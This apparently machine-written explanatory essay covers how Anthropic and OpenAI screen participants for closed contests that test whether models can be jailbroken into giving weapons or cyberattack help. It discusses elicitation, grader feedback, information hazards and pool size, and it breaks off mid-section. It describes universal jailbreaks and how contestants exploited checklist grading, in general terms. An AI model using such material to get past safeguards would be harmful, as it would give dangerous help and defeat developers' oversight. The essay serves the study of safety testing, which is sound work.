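# Vetting participants in closed contests that test for hazardous AI capabilities

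## Closed contests and how they choose participants

In AI testing, a closed contest is a prize competition that only approved people may enter and whose details the organiser keeps confidential. AI developers run these contests to learn whether outsiders can get dangerous help from a model. They worry most about help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and with serious cyberattacks. A model that can give such help has a hazardous capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run closed contests on these dangers since 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began its own series on biology in July 2025.

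Both companies modelled their contests on the bug bounty used in software security, in which a company publishes its rules and pays anyone who reports a flaw, on the reasoning that motivated outsiders will find flaws the staff missed. The AI developers, however, screen applicants, because a successful participant learns a working method for misusing a product on public sale, and perhaps the answer to a question about weapons. The people they admit make up the vetted pool. Screening can also exclude capable outsiders who lack the credentials, contacts or track record that the organiser looks for. People disagree about whether the protection is worth that loss, and the answer depends partly on what a contest is for.

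### Elicitation and the developer's own estimate

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, extra training or other means. Developers need it because nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its code. A language model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text. Developers discover its abilities by testing it, and the results depend on how they test. A model may fail a task when a tester asks once in plain words, but succeed when the tester gives it a worked example, a piece of software or a dozen more attempts.

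A tester's level of access can greatly change the results. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in planning and carrying out multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Under the filters that ordinary users face, all 50 attempts stopped at the first prompt. With the same model, four attempts succeeded under the lighter filters for approved defenders, and 34 succeeded under the setting for approved teams that simulate attacks. A tester who had only ordinary access and mistook refusal for inability would have concluded that the model couldn't complete any of the challenges.

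Even the 34 is a lower bound. Although a success proves that the ability exists, a failure shows only that this tester did not bring it out with the means used. The standard that matters is therefore adequate elicitation, which is testing thorough enough that further reasonable effort would not reveal a markedly stronger capability. This standard is awkward because it refers to effort that nobody has yet made, and a developer cannot show from its own records that it has met it.

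A developer can test its own model inadequately for lack of time or skill, without any wish to deceive. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risk, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A company's own staff can start earlier than an invited tester, but they too presumably work towards a launch date, and users will go on exploring the model long after that date. People who know machine learning well may also know little virology, and a team used to prompting its models in one way may not think of others.

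Financial incentives can push in the same direction, because a developer that finds less danger has less to pay for in protections. Anthropic (2025) expected that some future models might need stronger protections under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that governs how it develops and releases more capable models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system of classifiers, which are separate AI models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. One version added 23.7% to the computation that the main model required. The incentive can matter even if nobody falsifies a result, because staff may stop looking for danger once the results seem reassuring.

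Companies also face pressures the other way. A company that misses a dangerous ability may learn of it from an attack and then take the blame, and Anthropic now runs its stronger protections on deployed models. Outsiders cannot easily judge which pressures are stronger within a given company, which is much of the reason to want a check that does not rely on the company's word.

In principle a contest can supply that check. The developer fixes a set of tasks and records its own staff's best result. It then gives outsiders the same model, time to work and a cash prize for doing markedly better. If someone does, the developer's elicitation was not adequate, and the winning entry shows how much it missed. If nobody does, this null result supports the developer's figure only to the extent that the contestants were able, worked hard and cared about the prize.

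### Breaking safeguards and bringing out full capability

The contests that Anthropic and OpenAI run today are jailbreak contests. Participants win by getting past a model's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop it from giving harmful help. They must do this with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. In a full-capability contest, the organiser would instead switch the safeguards off and pay people to find the most that the model can do.

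A jailbreak contest yields only partial evidence about full capability, and the scoring of Anthropic's 2024 contest shows why. Sharma and colleagues first put each forbidden question to a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without training it to refuse. From the answers they drew up a checklist of key points for each question. A grading model then compared a contestant's answer with the checklist. If *s* is the contestant's score and *h* the average score of the unrestricted model's own answers, the contestant won credit for the question when

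*s* ≥ *h* / 2.

The quantity *h* comes from Anthropic's elicitation of its own model. If staff had prompted the unrestricted model poorly, *h* would have been too low and contestants would have won credit more easily, but nobody would have learned why. The checklist held only points that the unrestricted model had already made, so a contestant who drew out a better answer than anything on it would have earned nothing extra. Contestants did not see their scores either; Sharma and colleagues told them only which answers had passed the halfway mark. The contest could therefore reveal weaknesses in the safeguards, but not whether the developer had underrated the model behind them.

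The setting was also narrower than a capability evaluator would want. Contestants worked in a chatbot with ten preset questions, a limit that Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A full-capability contest would have to allow software tools, long projects and possibly extra training of the model, since a determined attacker might use them all.

Still, testing a model's safeguards overlaps with testing its capabilities. A person who gets a detailed and correct answer past the filters has shown both that the safeguards failed and that the model can produce the answer. Where safeguards hold, an ability that the developer overlooked reaches fewer people. But safeguards do not protect against misuse of a stolen copy of the model, or by users for whom the company has chosen to lift them.

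Anthropic has moved some way towards counting capability in its work on cyberattacks. In a post on its model Claude Fable 5, it proposed a draft scale for the severity of a jailbreak, built on four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what an attacker already has, scoring stops and the report counts as informational, however ingenious the method. Because the scale compares the jailbreak with other tools on the market, it does not show whether the developer's estimate of its own model was right.

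The closest existing thing to full-capability testing by outsiders is invited evaluation, such as SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the model, including one without the outer filters or the model's own trained refusals on biology. On its benchmarks, SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. It said its most consequential finding was that an early variant, with the outer filters off, rarely refused requests on one misuse benchmark. After learning of this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all. The evaluation was not a contest, since it had no rival participants or prize, but it shows that a developer will give a model without safeguards to outsiders it trusts.

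In a jailbreak contest, most participants see mainly refusals, and only the successful ones see anything dangerous. In a full-capability contest, every participant would see unfiltered answers from the first day. Screening rules that suffice for jailbreak contests may therefore be too loose for full-capability contests, and the published experience is an uncertain guide for them because almost all of it comes from jailbreak contests.

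### What developers ask of applicants

Closed contests screen participants through tests of expertise, identity and intent, and through entry by invitation. Developers also require participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they saw, did or found. The NDA doesn't screen anyone, but developers rely on it to cover what the other four methods miss.

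To judge expertise, developers ask applicants about their experience and past results. Anthropic's call for its 2024 contest, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, invited experienced AI security researchers and people with a record of finding jailbreaks. OpenAI has asked for experience in security, in chemical and biological risk, or in AI red teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. The immediate purpose of these criteria is to prevent a flood of poor reports. Anthropic said it kept its 2025 round closed so that it could answer submissions promptly. A second purpose is to make null results informative, which they would not be if the contestants lacked skill.

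The relevant expertise covers two skills, getting answers out of a guarded model and judging whether the science in them is right, and few people have both. In jailbreak contests the organiser grades the answers itself, so it can recruit mainly for skill with models. A full-capability contest would also need scientists, because its purpose would be to recognise answers better than those the developer already had.

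To identify participants, OpenAI asks for a name and an affiliation and admits only people who already have a ChatGPT account. Anthropic requires an account with HackerOne, the security firm through which it runs its contests, and has participants open their Claude developer account with an email address that HackerOne issues. These steps let the companies link an account's activity to a person, and make it harder to enter anonymously or to return under another name after a ban. Neither company's published terms mention an identity document or a background check, though either may run further checks privately.

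Anthropic goes further when it releases cyber capabilities to working professionals. Help Net Security reported in October 2026 that its Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Security teams, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws, can get the lowest tier within days. The middle tier, which allows simulated attacks, takes up to a few weeks to review and is closed to individuals. For the highest tier, which covers systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. With some exceptions, applicants must also let the company retain their data to watch for misuse. The entry check for the jailbreak contests is light by comparison, and the program suggests what a developer might demand before letting a crowd of contestants work on a model with no safeguards switched on.

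Intent is the hardest thing to test. Developers want to keep out anyone who would use the dangerous answers themselves, or who would keep a jailbreak and report nothing. In 2024, Anthropic asked applicants open-ended questions and had the answers marked for ethics. OpenAI relies more on reputation, using a list of trusted people and asking for a track record. Someone who has reported flaws for years, and could have sold them, has given some evidence of good faith. But written answers come from the applicants themselves, and a careful liar can write good ones. Harmful intent is also probably very rare among applicants before screening, so a developer could admit only honest people for years without knowing whether its questions had helped.

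Entry by invitation lets the developer set the size of the pool and fill part of it with people it already knows. Anthropic said in 2024 that starting with invitations would let it refine its processes, and that it planned to open the programme more widely later. A small pool also means that few people see the forbidden questions. But people on a company's list tend to have worked with that company or its associates, and may use the same methods of attack.

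The NDA guards against an information hazard, the risk that true information reaches someone who could do harm with it. The most obvious example is a jailbreak that circulates before the developer has fixed the weakness. Details of how the filters work would also help attackers, and if the test questions leaked, the developer would have to write new ones. An NDA deters people who have something to lose from a lawsuit. It does much less to deter someone planning a mass attack, who would worry little about being sued for breach of contract. It also binds honest participants who might want to publish criticism of the company.

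### Anthropic's programme from 2024

Before the summer of 2024, Anthropic already ran an invitation-only bounty with HackerOne for safety problems in its released models. The new contest tested unreleased safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. It took applications until 16 August and promised to contact selected applicants in the autumn.

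Sharma and colleagues give the fullest account of admission that either company has published. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, all but six of whom came through an announcement on its website. It looked for people with available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. To apply these criteria, the researchers had Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus score applicants' answers to the open-ended questions from 1 to 5 each for effort, skill and ethics. They admitted the highest scorers.

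Marking by a model is cheap and treats every applicant alike, and it may well separate careful applicants from careless ones. It is a weak test of character, though, because Claude 3 Opus assessed only what the applicants wrote. Anthropic also invited about one person for every two applications, so the pass mark cannot have been very demanding unless the applicants were an unusually strong group.

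Anthropic screened for expertise less strictly than its call for applications implied. Applicants rated their own jailbreaking experience by choosing one of three descriptions: new and looking to get started, part-time or hobbyist, and full-time bug-bounty hunter. Most of those invited reported prior experience, and a fair number were full-time hunters, but Anthropic also admitted what the researchers call motivated newcomers, alongside professors and seasoned contractors. Not everyone invited became active. The researchers counted 183 active participants, defined as those who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

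The contestants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by an early version of the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues told them how the system was designed and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the questions themselves revealed nothing dangerous. Payment rose with the number of questions a contestant got the model to answer. For most of the contest, a contestant could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. Contestants who reported a jailbreak also had to supply their message identifiers so that the organisers could confirm that the model had produced the text. No one found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 to participants for answering surveys about their hours.

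Anthropic also ran a public challenge on the same kind of safeguard. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, it had eight levels and paid $10,000 to the first participant to pass them all with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single one. A second closed round in May 2025 tested an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a top reward of $25,000. Anthropic started it with the participants from the 2024 contest and let new researchers apply for an invitation. The round ended on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved its participants to a new invitation-only programme on the newly released Claude Opus 4 and kept applications open. It also began to let the public report universal jailbreaks found on social media or forums that drew out information on biological threats.

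Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a help page dated 16 March 2026, gives the current terms. The programme now runs continuously, and Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. It pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are, and makes the final judgment itself. Participants get free access to a copy of the company's latest and most advanced model with its live classifiers, which they may use only for authorised testing. The programme has narrowed to biology. Only accepted participants see Anthropic's set of harmful biological questions, and they may not share them.

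Every participant signs an NDA before joining. Participants may disclose that the programme exists and that Anthropic selected them for it. Without express permission they may not disclose:

- any jailbreak or vulnerability, including one that Anthropic has already fixed;
- the set of test questions;
- details of the classifiers and other safety measures;
- information about the models under test;
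- the identity of other participants;
- anything else about the programme.

The ban on disclosing jailbreaks applies even after they are repaired, which is stricter than the danger of an unrepaired weakness would require. Anthropic might argue that an old method can serve as the starting point for a new one. The last item is broader and would cover a participant's opinion of how well the contest was run. Anthropic, however, may use, store, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. The public therefore learns only what the company decides to release about these contests, though it released a good deal about the 2024 contest.

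Anthropic has a separate arrangement for cyberattacks. When it made Claude Fable 5 available again in 2026, it opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of that model.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has relied on private contests for biology from the start. It excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty and directs interested researchers to apply for private campaigns on particular harms.

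The first biology contest tested ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), dated 17 July, contestants had to find one prompt that would make the model answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh conversation. The first to succeed would receive $25,000. The first team to get all ten answered with several different prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. OpenAI invited a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers and considered new applicants who sent their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan by 29 July, the day testing began. All participants had to sign an NDA covering every prompt, model answer, finding and communication.

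Two further rounds kept this design with changes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required the winning prompt to avoid setting off the company's automated moderation. The page is dated 5 September 2025, but OpenAI had opened applications on 25 August. In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI cut the questions from ten to five, removed chemistry from the description, dropped the prize for using several prompts and confined testing to Codex Desktop, one of its desktop applications. Cyber Security News (2026) gave the testing period as 28 April to 27 July.

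On 9 July 2026, before that round had finished, OpenAI made it a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The new reward applied to both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6, but after 27 July only GPT-5.6 remained in scope.

| Contest | Applications | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 to 29 July 2025 | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
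| GPT-5 | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | Five, biology | $25,000, then $50,000 from 9 July |
| Standing programme, from GPT-5.6 | Rolling, since 9 July 2026 | A fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

Applicants to the standing programme give their name, affiliation and experience. They must already have a ChatGPT account, and they sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them. People who had applied for the GPT-5.5 round did not need to apply again. The listed requirements no longer include the 150-word plan from 2025, which was the only item that showed how an applicant thought. Without it, the decision must rest more on affiliation and past record, where outsiders are weakest.

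OpenAI's announcements do not describe how the company compiled its list of trusted red-teamers, who judges new applications, or by what standard. They also give no figures for applicants or admissions, so readers cannot use the size of the pool to weigh a null result. Anthropic's 2024 pool, by comparison, had 405 members, about 183 of them active.

The prizes also create different incentives. In its three dated rounds, OpenAI promised the top award to the first true universal jailbreak, so a contestant who suspected that someone else was ahead had less reason to continue. Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak. OpenAI's test is easier to understand, though, because a prompt wins only if it clears every question, whereas Anthropic's sliding scale leaves contestants to guess what a partial success is worth.

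As of 29 October 2026, OpenAI's page for the standing programme still listed GPT-5.6 as the model in scope, although the company had already released GPT-6 Astra. The newer model may still have been tested. OpenAI had promised in July to tell its researchers about changes of scope, and could have done so privately. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also credits a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing, which could equally refer to the biology bounty or to invited evaluators.

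In November 2026, OpenAI announced plans for a new security sprint with outside researchers and raised its bug bounty rewards for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, as Ticong reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026). That is more than three times what it had offered in July for a universal jailbreak in biology.

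## The case for a small, vetted pool

Before developers ran prize contests, they had hand-picked experts test models for dangerous biological knowledge, and much of the argument for a closed pool comes from that work. In the first half of 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tried to get harmful biological information out of its model. The experts used a secure interface built for the project, without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic withheld most of the findings as highly sensitive and concluded that such testing needs trusted partners and strong information security. In *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), it urged policymakers to encourage testing by "vetted (and eventually, certified) outside groups".

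Anthropic had taken a looser approach to general harms, using crowdworkers and letting them choose their own attacks. Its case for closed testing is therefore specific to weapons, and depends on what participants might learn and what they need to know to do the testing.

### What a contest teaches its participants

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also warns that the testing can itself create information hazards, and recommends tight control of information, strict rules on access and responsible disclosure.

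People who work on biological risk take similar care over what they publish. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of AI systems built for biological research, omits its exact test prompts for safety reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in its *AI-Bio Workstream* that publications on AI and biological threats can create hazards, and it has domain experts review its own before release. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that developers publish one example question from each test, with dangerous details such as the name of the virus removed. Specialists who would remove a virus's name from a single example would probably object to a contest that gives every question to anyone who signs up.

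Participants in a contest can learn which questions matter, what the answers are, which methods get past the filters and, from the grading, which answers are good. The grades may be the most useful of these to an attacker because they are hard to get elsewhere. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. A copy of Claude compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and decided whether it contained enough of the same detail. Sharma and colleagues later acknowledged that this grader gave participants a tighter feedback loop than a real attacker would have. A real attacker could test an answer only by following it, which is slower and much harder.

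Feedback from a grader can greatly improve a novice's chance of getting a full set of working instructions. Suppose that a weapon takes ten steps, that a guarded model gives a usable answer to each step 60% of the time, and that a novice cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The novice's chance of getting ten good answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If a grader marks each answer and the novice can retry each failed step once, the chance of a good answer to each step rises to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The chance of ten good answers is then 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%, almost thirty times higher. Sharma and colleagues used the 60% figure, based on their most successful contestant, in a simplified model of their own. Real attempts would not be independent of each other, and someone with ten good answers would still have to do the laboratory work.

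That calculation assumes that the contest questions match the steps of a real process and that the grader can identify which answers work. The grader in the demo checked only whether an answer resembled what Anthropic's unguarded model would have written. If that model was wrong, the grader would have approved answers that made the same mistake. Grading therefore becomes more hazardous as models become more accurate.

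Developers can also reduce the hazard without screening anyone, as Anthropic did in its 2024 contest by using harmless questions and limiting feedback. But harmless questions make a contest less informative. In that contest, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so the choice of questions strongly affected the result. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a malicious person would really need answered, which are the ones a developer least wants to publish. Perhaps the best argument for closed entry is that it lets a developer test with realistic questions, as Anthropic's current programme does.

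A bad actor could attack a model already on sale without entering the contest. Entering would also give them the questions, the grades and some freedom to practise. Sharma and colleagues point out that in normal operation Anthropic could investigate users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, and update the classifiers in response. During the demo it left the classifiers unchanged. If the model is unreleased or has no safeguards, the contest would also give bad actors access to it, so the argument for keeping strangers out is much stronger.

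Anthropic evidently thought an open contest could be acceptable despite the hazard, since it ran the demo on chemical weapons with 339 participants and an automatic grader. The hazard depends on the model, the questions and the feedback, so a developer could accept it for one contest but not another.

Information can escape through a participant who means harm or through an honest one who is careless. Screening for intent helps only with the first, and only if it can detect bad intent. A developer can rely on the NDA and a small pool to guard against carelessness. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each participant independently had a 0.5% chance of letting something slip. The information would stay secret about 90% of the time with a pool of 20, but only about 13% of the time with a pool of 405, the number Anthropic invited to a closed contest in 2024.

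### Who can judge a dangerous answer

Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models get better at reasoning about advanced subjects, people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for closed testing by domain experts. Such testing costs more than running a model through a standard set of questions, but it is more accurate because the experts can bring in sensitive details.

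Anthropic's 2024 contest shows how grading by checklist can go wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that contestants behind the most serious reports earned high scores in two main ways. Some reworded the question until it sounded harmless, and others drew out answers long enough to cover many items on the checklist. When the researchers read high-scoring answers themselves, they found many that counted as dangerous under the checklist but left out the context a person would need to act on them. They judged many of these answers substantially less helpful than those of a model without safeguards, and concluded that contestants had mainly exploited the grading instead of defeating the filters.

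A developer that trusted such scores could pay for text of little use to an attacker and overestimate what its filters let through. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a checklist may also make the opposite error and miss a dangerous answer.

Yet the contestants who exploited the checklist had all passed Anthropic's selection. Tighter entry rules would not have stopped them, because Anthropic paid according to the checklist and they responded to that incentive. The grading needed expert knowledge, which an organiser can supply whoever the contestants are. OpenAI did something similar when it tested its openly released gpt-oss models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it wrote its questions and marking schemes on biological threats with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. An AI model then marked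 the answers, and OpenAI checked its marks against those of a trusted biosecurity expert and adjusted the marking scheme. A contest could use graders like these without requiring contestants to have any qualification in biology.

Contestants as well as graders would need expertise in a full-capability contest. A contestant who cannot spot a subtle error in a laboratory procedure will not know to prompt the model again, and may stop at an answer that only looks complete.

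Few people know both biology and jailbreaking. To get around this, OpenAI pairs biologists with red-teamers for its most sophisticated tests, according to *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Experts can also learn to jailbreak during the project, as the biosecurity experts who worked with Anthropic did in 2023. Either way, the developer needs to screen for skill, and could do so with a harmless test of biology or prompting instead of relying on job titles or past contacts.

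Screening for skill has a drawback, however, because the people best able to recognise a correct answer are also among the best able to use it. An expert would already know much of the material and so would learn less from the model than a novice, but would need less help to put the rest into practice. A developer that recruits skilled biologists for a full-capability contest therefore has more reason to worry about their intent than one that recruits hobbyists for a jailbreak contest.

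Expert judges cannot settle every case either. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cautions that human raters may lack knowledge or have biases that make their judgments inconsistent, and cites a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, on how widely experts differ over the biological threat from AI. In *Artificial intelligence* (The Irish Times, 2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said there was no scientific consensus on the level of risk. Steph Guerra of RAND, a US think tank, said the question is hard to settle because nobody can run an end-to-end test in which a person builds a bioweapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that detecting a jump in biological ability would typically require slow and costly laboratory experiments.

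All three were speaking about AI and biology in general, not about contests. But their remarks strengthen the case for expert judges, because an organiser can't just try out an answer to see whether it works. They also support using several judges who work independently, since experts with the same background may make the same mistake. Outsiders also need to know how qualified the testers were. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI system under test, which a closed contest could do without revealing anyone's name or any dangerous detail.

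### Early models, feedback and triage

A small pool can test a model before the public gets it. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing after release gives the most realistic picture of a product's protections, but by then users already have access. Testing a version without safeguards can show a developer the underlying risk early enough to affect its plans. SecureBio, for example, tested a model before release and found that it scored higher on a virology benchmark than any other model SecureBio had tried. In its closed round in May 2025, Anthropic likewise gave participants access to classifiers that it had not yet deployed. A developer would be reluctant to give such access to thousands of strangers, if only because of the risk to its commercial secrets.

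Ahmad and colleagues also describe drawbacks of early access. An early version may not show everything the finished model can do, and later changes may make the results obsolete. Participants with their own research or business interests may gain an unfair advantage over people who have to wait for the release. A small pool makes this last problem worse because the same few people may get the advantage repeatedly.

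Anthropic gave a more modest reason for making entry by invitation, saying it wanted to refine its processes and respond promptly. The 2024 contest produced 113 reports over about two months, or roughly two a day. The triage team marked 17 as not applicable. Sharma and colleagues discarded nine more for attacking the wrong subject and two that later submissions had replaced, leaving 85. Staff at HackerOne used Claude to grade the answers to each question, and the organisers reran the grading on stronger reports to verify them. This workload was manageable, but it might not have been if Anthropic had admitted anyone who asked.

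The public demo handled far more traffic, with over 300,000 chats in a week, because its grader needed no staff for each attempt. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, but Sharma and colleagues estimated that rerunning it would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of all submissions. People still had to decide at the end whether the methods of the four participants who passed every level counted as universal. An organiser can therefore handle a large number of entrants as long as it can automate the early grading.

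But automatic grading undermines the argument about information hazards, because the instant grades that let an organiser handle a crowd also give every contestant the quick feedback that a real attacker lacks. The organiser could hold the grades back until the contest ended, but then contestants could not use them to improve, and a null result would be weaker evidence. With a small pool, people can grade the answers carefully and the organiser can decide how much to tell each participant.

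A small pool also makes it easier to look after participants. Ahmad and colleagues warn that people who spend long hours thinking like attackers and reading harmful material may suffer psychological harm, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. A company can provide these more easily for 20 people than for several thousand.

These practical reasons justify limiting the number of participants, and a developer could do that without judging anyone's character. If staff time were the only constraint, the developer could choose participants at random. Screening for skill and effort would make better use of the places, though fewer than half of the people Anthropic chose that way in 2024 became active.

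Practical limits such as a shortage of staff should also ease as an organiser gains experience and its tools improve. But Anthropic planned in 2024 to open its programme more widely and still admitted only approved applicants in 2026, so a shortage of staff is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The need to keep its biological questions secret explains the restriction better, and improved triage would not remove that need.

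## The case for admitting unvetted outsiders

When OpenAI invited applications for its GPT-5.5 biology contest in April 2026, a commenter in an online discussion compared the plan to asking people with doctorates in computer science to set a record for finishing a video game quickly. The commenter suspected that the people with the most talent for it "aren't the type to get onto 'a vetted list'". Someone can be very good at breaking models without a degree, an employer or a public record in security. Such a person would have little to write on OpenAI's form, which asks for a name, an affiliation and experience. OpenAI kept unsuccessful applications open for later cohorts, but it would judge them on the same information.

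The objection applies less to Anthropic's 2024 contest, which admitted hobbyists and newcomers and marked applicants on their answers. But this marking favoured people who could explain themselves well in writing. Someone with an unusual approach may describe it badly, or get a low mark because it looks unpromising.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) proposes prizes, open to anyone, for elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do in cyberattacks. They note that safety organisations usually do their elicitation in-house, and that some published estimates have been far too low. On its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, Meta originally reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of attack that exploit errors in how a program handles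 memory. The security team Project Zero changed the software around the model and reached 100% and 76%. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, earlier researchers had reported at most 40% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a Palisade team reached 92% after five weeks of work.

These gains show how wrong a first estimate can be. But they came from professional teams that would probably pass any developer's screening, so they are better evidence for getting a second opinion than for admitting unvetted outsiders.

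Palisade's recruiting experience is more relevant to invitation lists. For a hacking contest in March 2025, Petrov and Volkov invited 14 teams to enter AI agents: nine startups, three research teams and two leading AI developers. They expected the startups to want the publicity, but none took part, and only two of the 14 teams accepted. Four other teams asked to join without an invitation, and one of them, CAI, finished ahead of every other AI entry. An invitation-only contest would have missed CAI, though one that screened applicants might have admitted it, since its makers were a startup in the field.

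Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, also want evaluators to involve the public, partly because outsiders can reveal uses that nobody anticipated. They discuss AI's longer-term effects in areas such as education and healthcare, so they give only general support to opening a contest on weapons to outsiders.

### Numbers against skill

A developer can already try whatever its own experts would think of, and can hire more experts like them. A contest adds something only if a contestant tries what the staff would not. Let *p* be the chance that one contestant finds a route the staff missed, and suppose that *n* contestants work independently. Each fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

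1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each contestant has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% with 30 contestants and 78% with 300. Thirty contestants who each have a 5% chance do about as well as the 300, at 79%. When individual chances are small, the overall chance depends roughly on the number of contestants multiplied by each one's chance. To get the same result from a tenth of the pool, a developer therefore needs contestants who are about ten times as likely to succeed.

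That condition is stricter than it looks, because the developer raises the average mainly by turning away weaker applicants, each of whom had a small chance of success. Suppose 300 people apply, 30 with a 3% chance each and 270 with a 0.2% chance each. A perfect screen that admits only the best 30 gives a 60% chance of a discovery, while admitting everyone gives 77%. If the set of applicants is fixed and they would behave the same way in either contest, screening can never improve the chance of a discovery, and it leaves that chance unchanged only if the rejected applicants had no chance of success.

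Screening can still work better than open admission if contestants are more effective in a small pool. Organizers can give a small group better questions, access and feedback, and contestants may also put in more effort when they have fewer competitors. If 30 equally able people compete for a single $25,000 prize that someone is sure to win, each has an expected reward of about $830. With 300 entrants, the expected reward falls to about $83, and a skilled person may decide to spend the time elsewhere. Paying for every novel jailbreak, as Anthropic does, reduces this problem.

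The case for admitting unvetted outsiders is strongest when extra entrants cost little and do not discourage the others. It is weaker when opening the contest to everyone forces the developer to run a worse test.

### When contestants think alike

The formula assumes that contestants succeed or fail independently, but people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody in a like-minded pool would ever think of the route. The pool's chance of finding it then cannot exceed 50%, no matter how many people join or how long they work. Suppose also that each member has a 5% chance of finding the route if it is within the pool's reach. Then 30 people have a 39% chance overall, and 300 people have only a 50% chance. Adding a second pool of 30 people who think differently, and who have a separate 50% chance of being unable to think of the route, raises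 the first 30's chance from 39% to a combined 63%.

If the developer's staff think like the contestants, the staff's own search further limits what the contest can add. Suppose that an undiscovered route exists, that there is an even chance it lies within the staff's way of thinking, and that the staff would find 90% of the routes within it. If they search and find nothing, the chance that the route lies outside their way of thinking rises from 50% to 91%, which is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05). A contest that recruits more people like the staff then has at most a 9% chance of finding it, and less if the staff searched more thoroughly.

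Variety seems to me the best argument for outsiders, but open entry doesn't guarantee it. People who learned jailbreaking on the same forums will try the same tricks, and many may ask the same AI model for ideas. A developer could also seek variety in a closed pool by inviting translators and chemistry teachers along with security researchers. But its staff would have to guess which backgrounds might produce ideas they cannot foresee, and open entry avoids that guess.

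### Hong and Page's theorem

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) set out conditions under which a random group beats a group of the best. They begin with a choice much like a contest organiser's. An organisation tests 1,000 applicants, who score between 60% and 90%, and must decide whether to hire the 20 top scorers or 20 applicants at random.

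In their model, each solver starts from a possible solution and uses a fixed method to improve it, stopping at a local optimum, a solution that the method cannot improve. The next solver continues from there, so the group gets stuck only at a solution that no member can improve.

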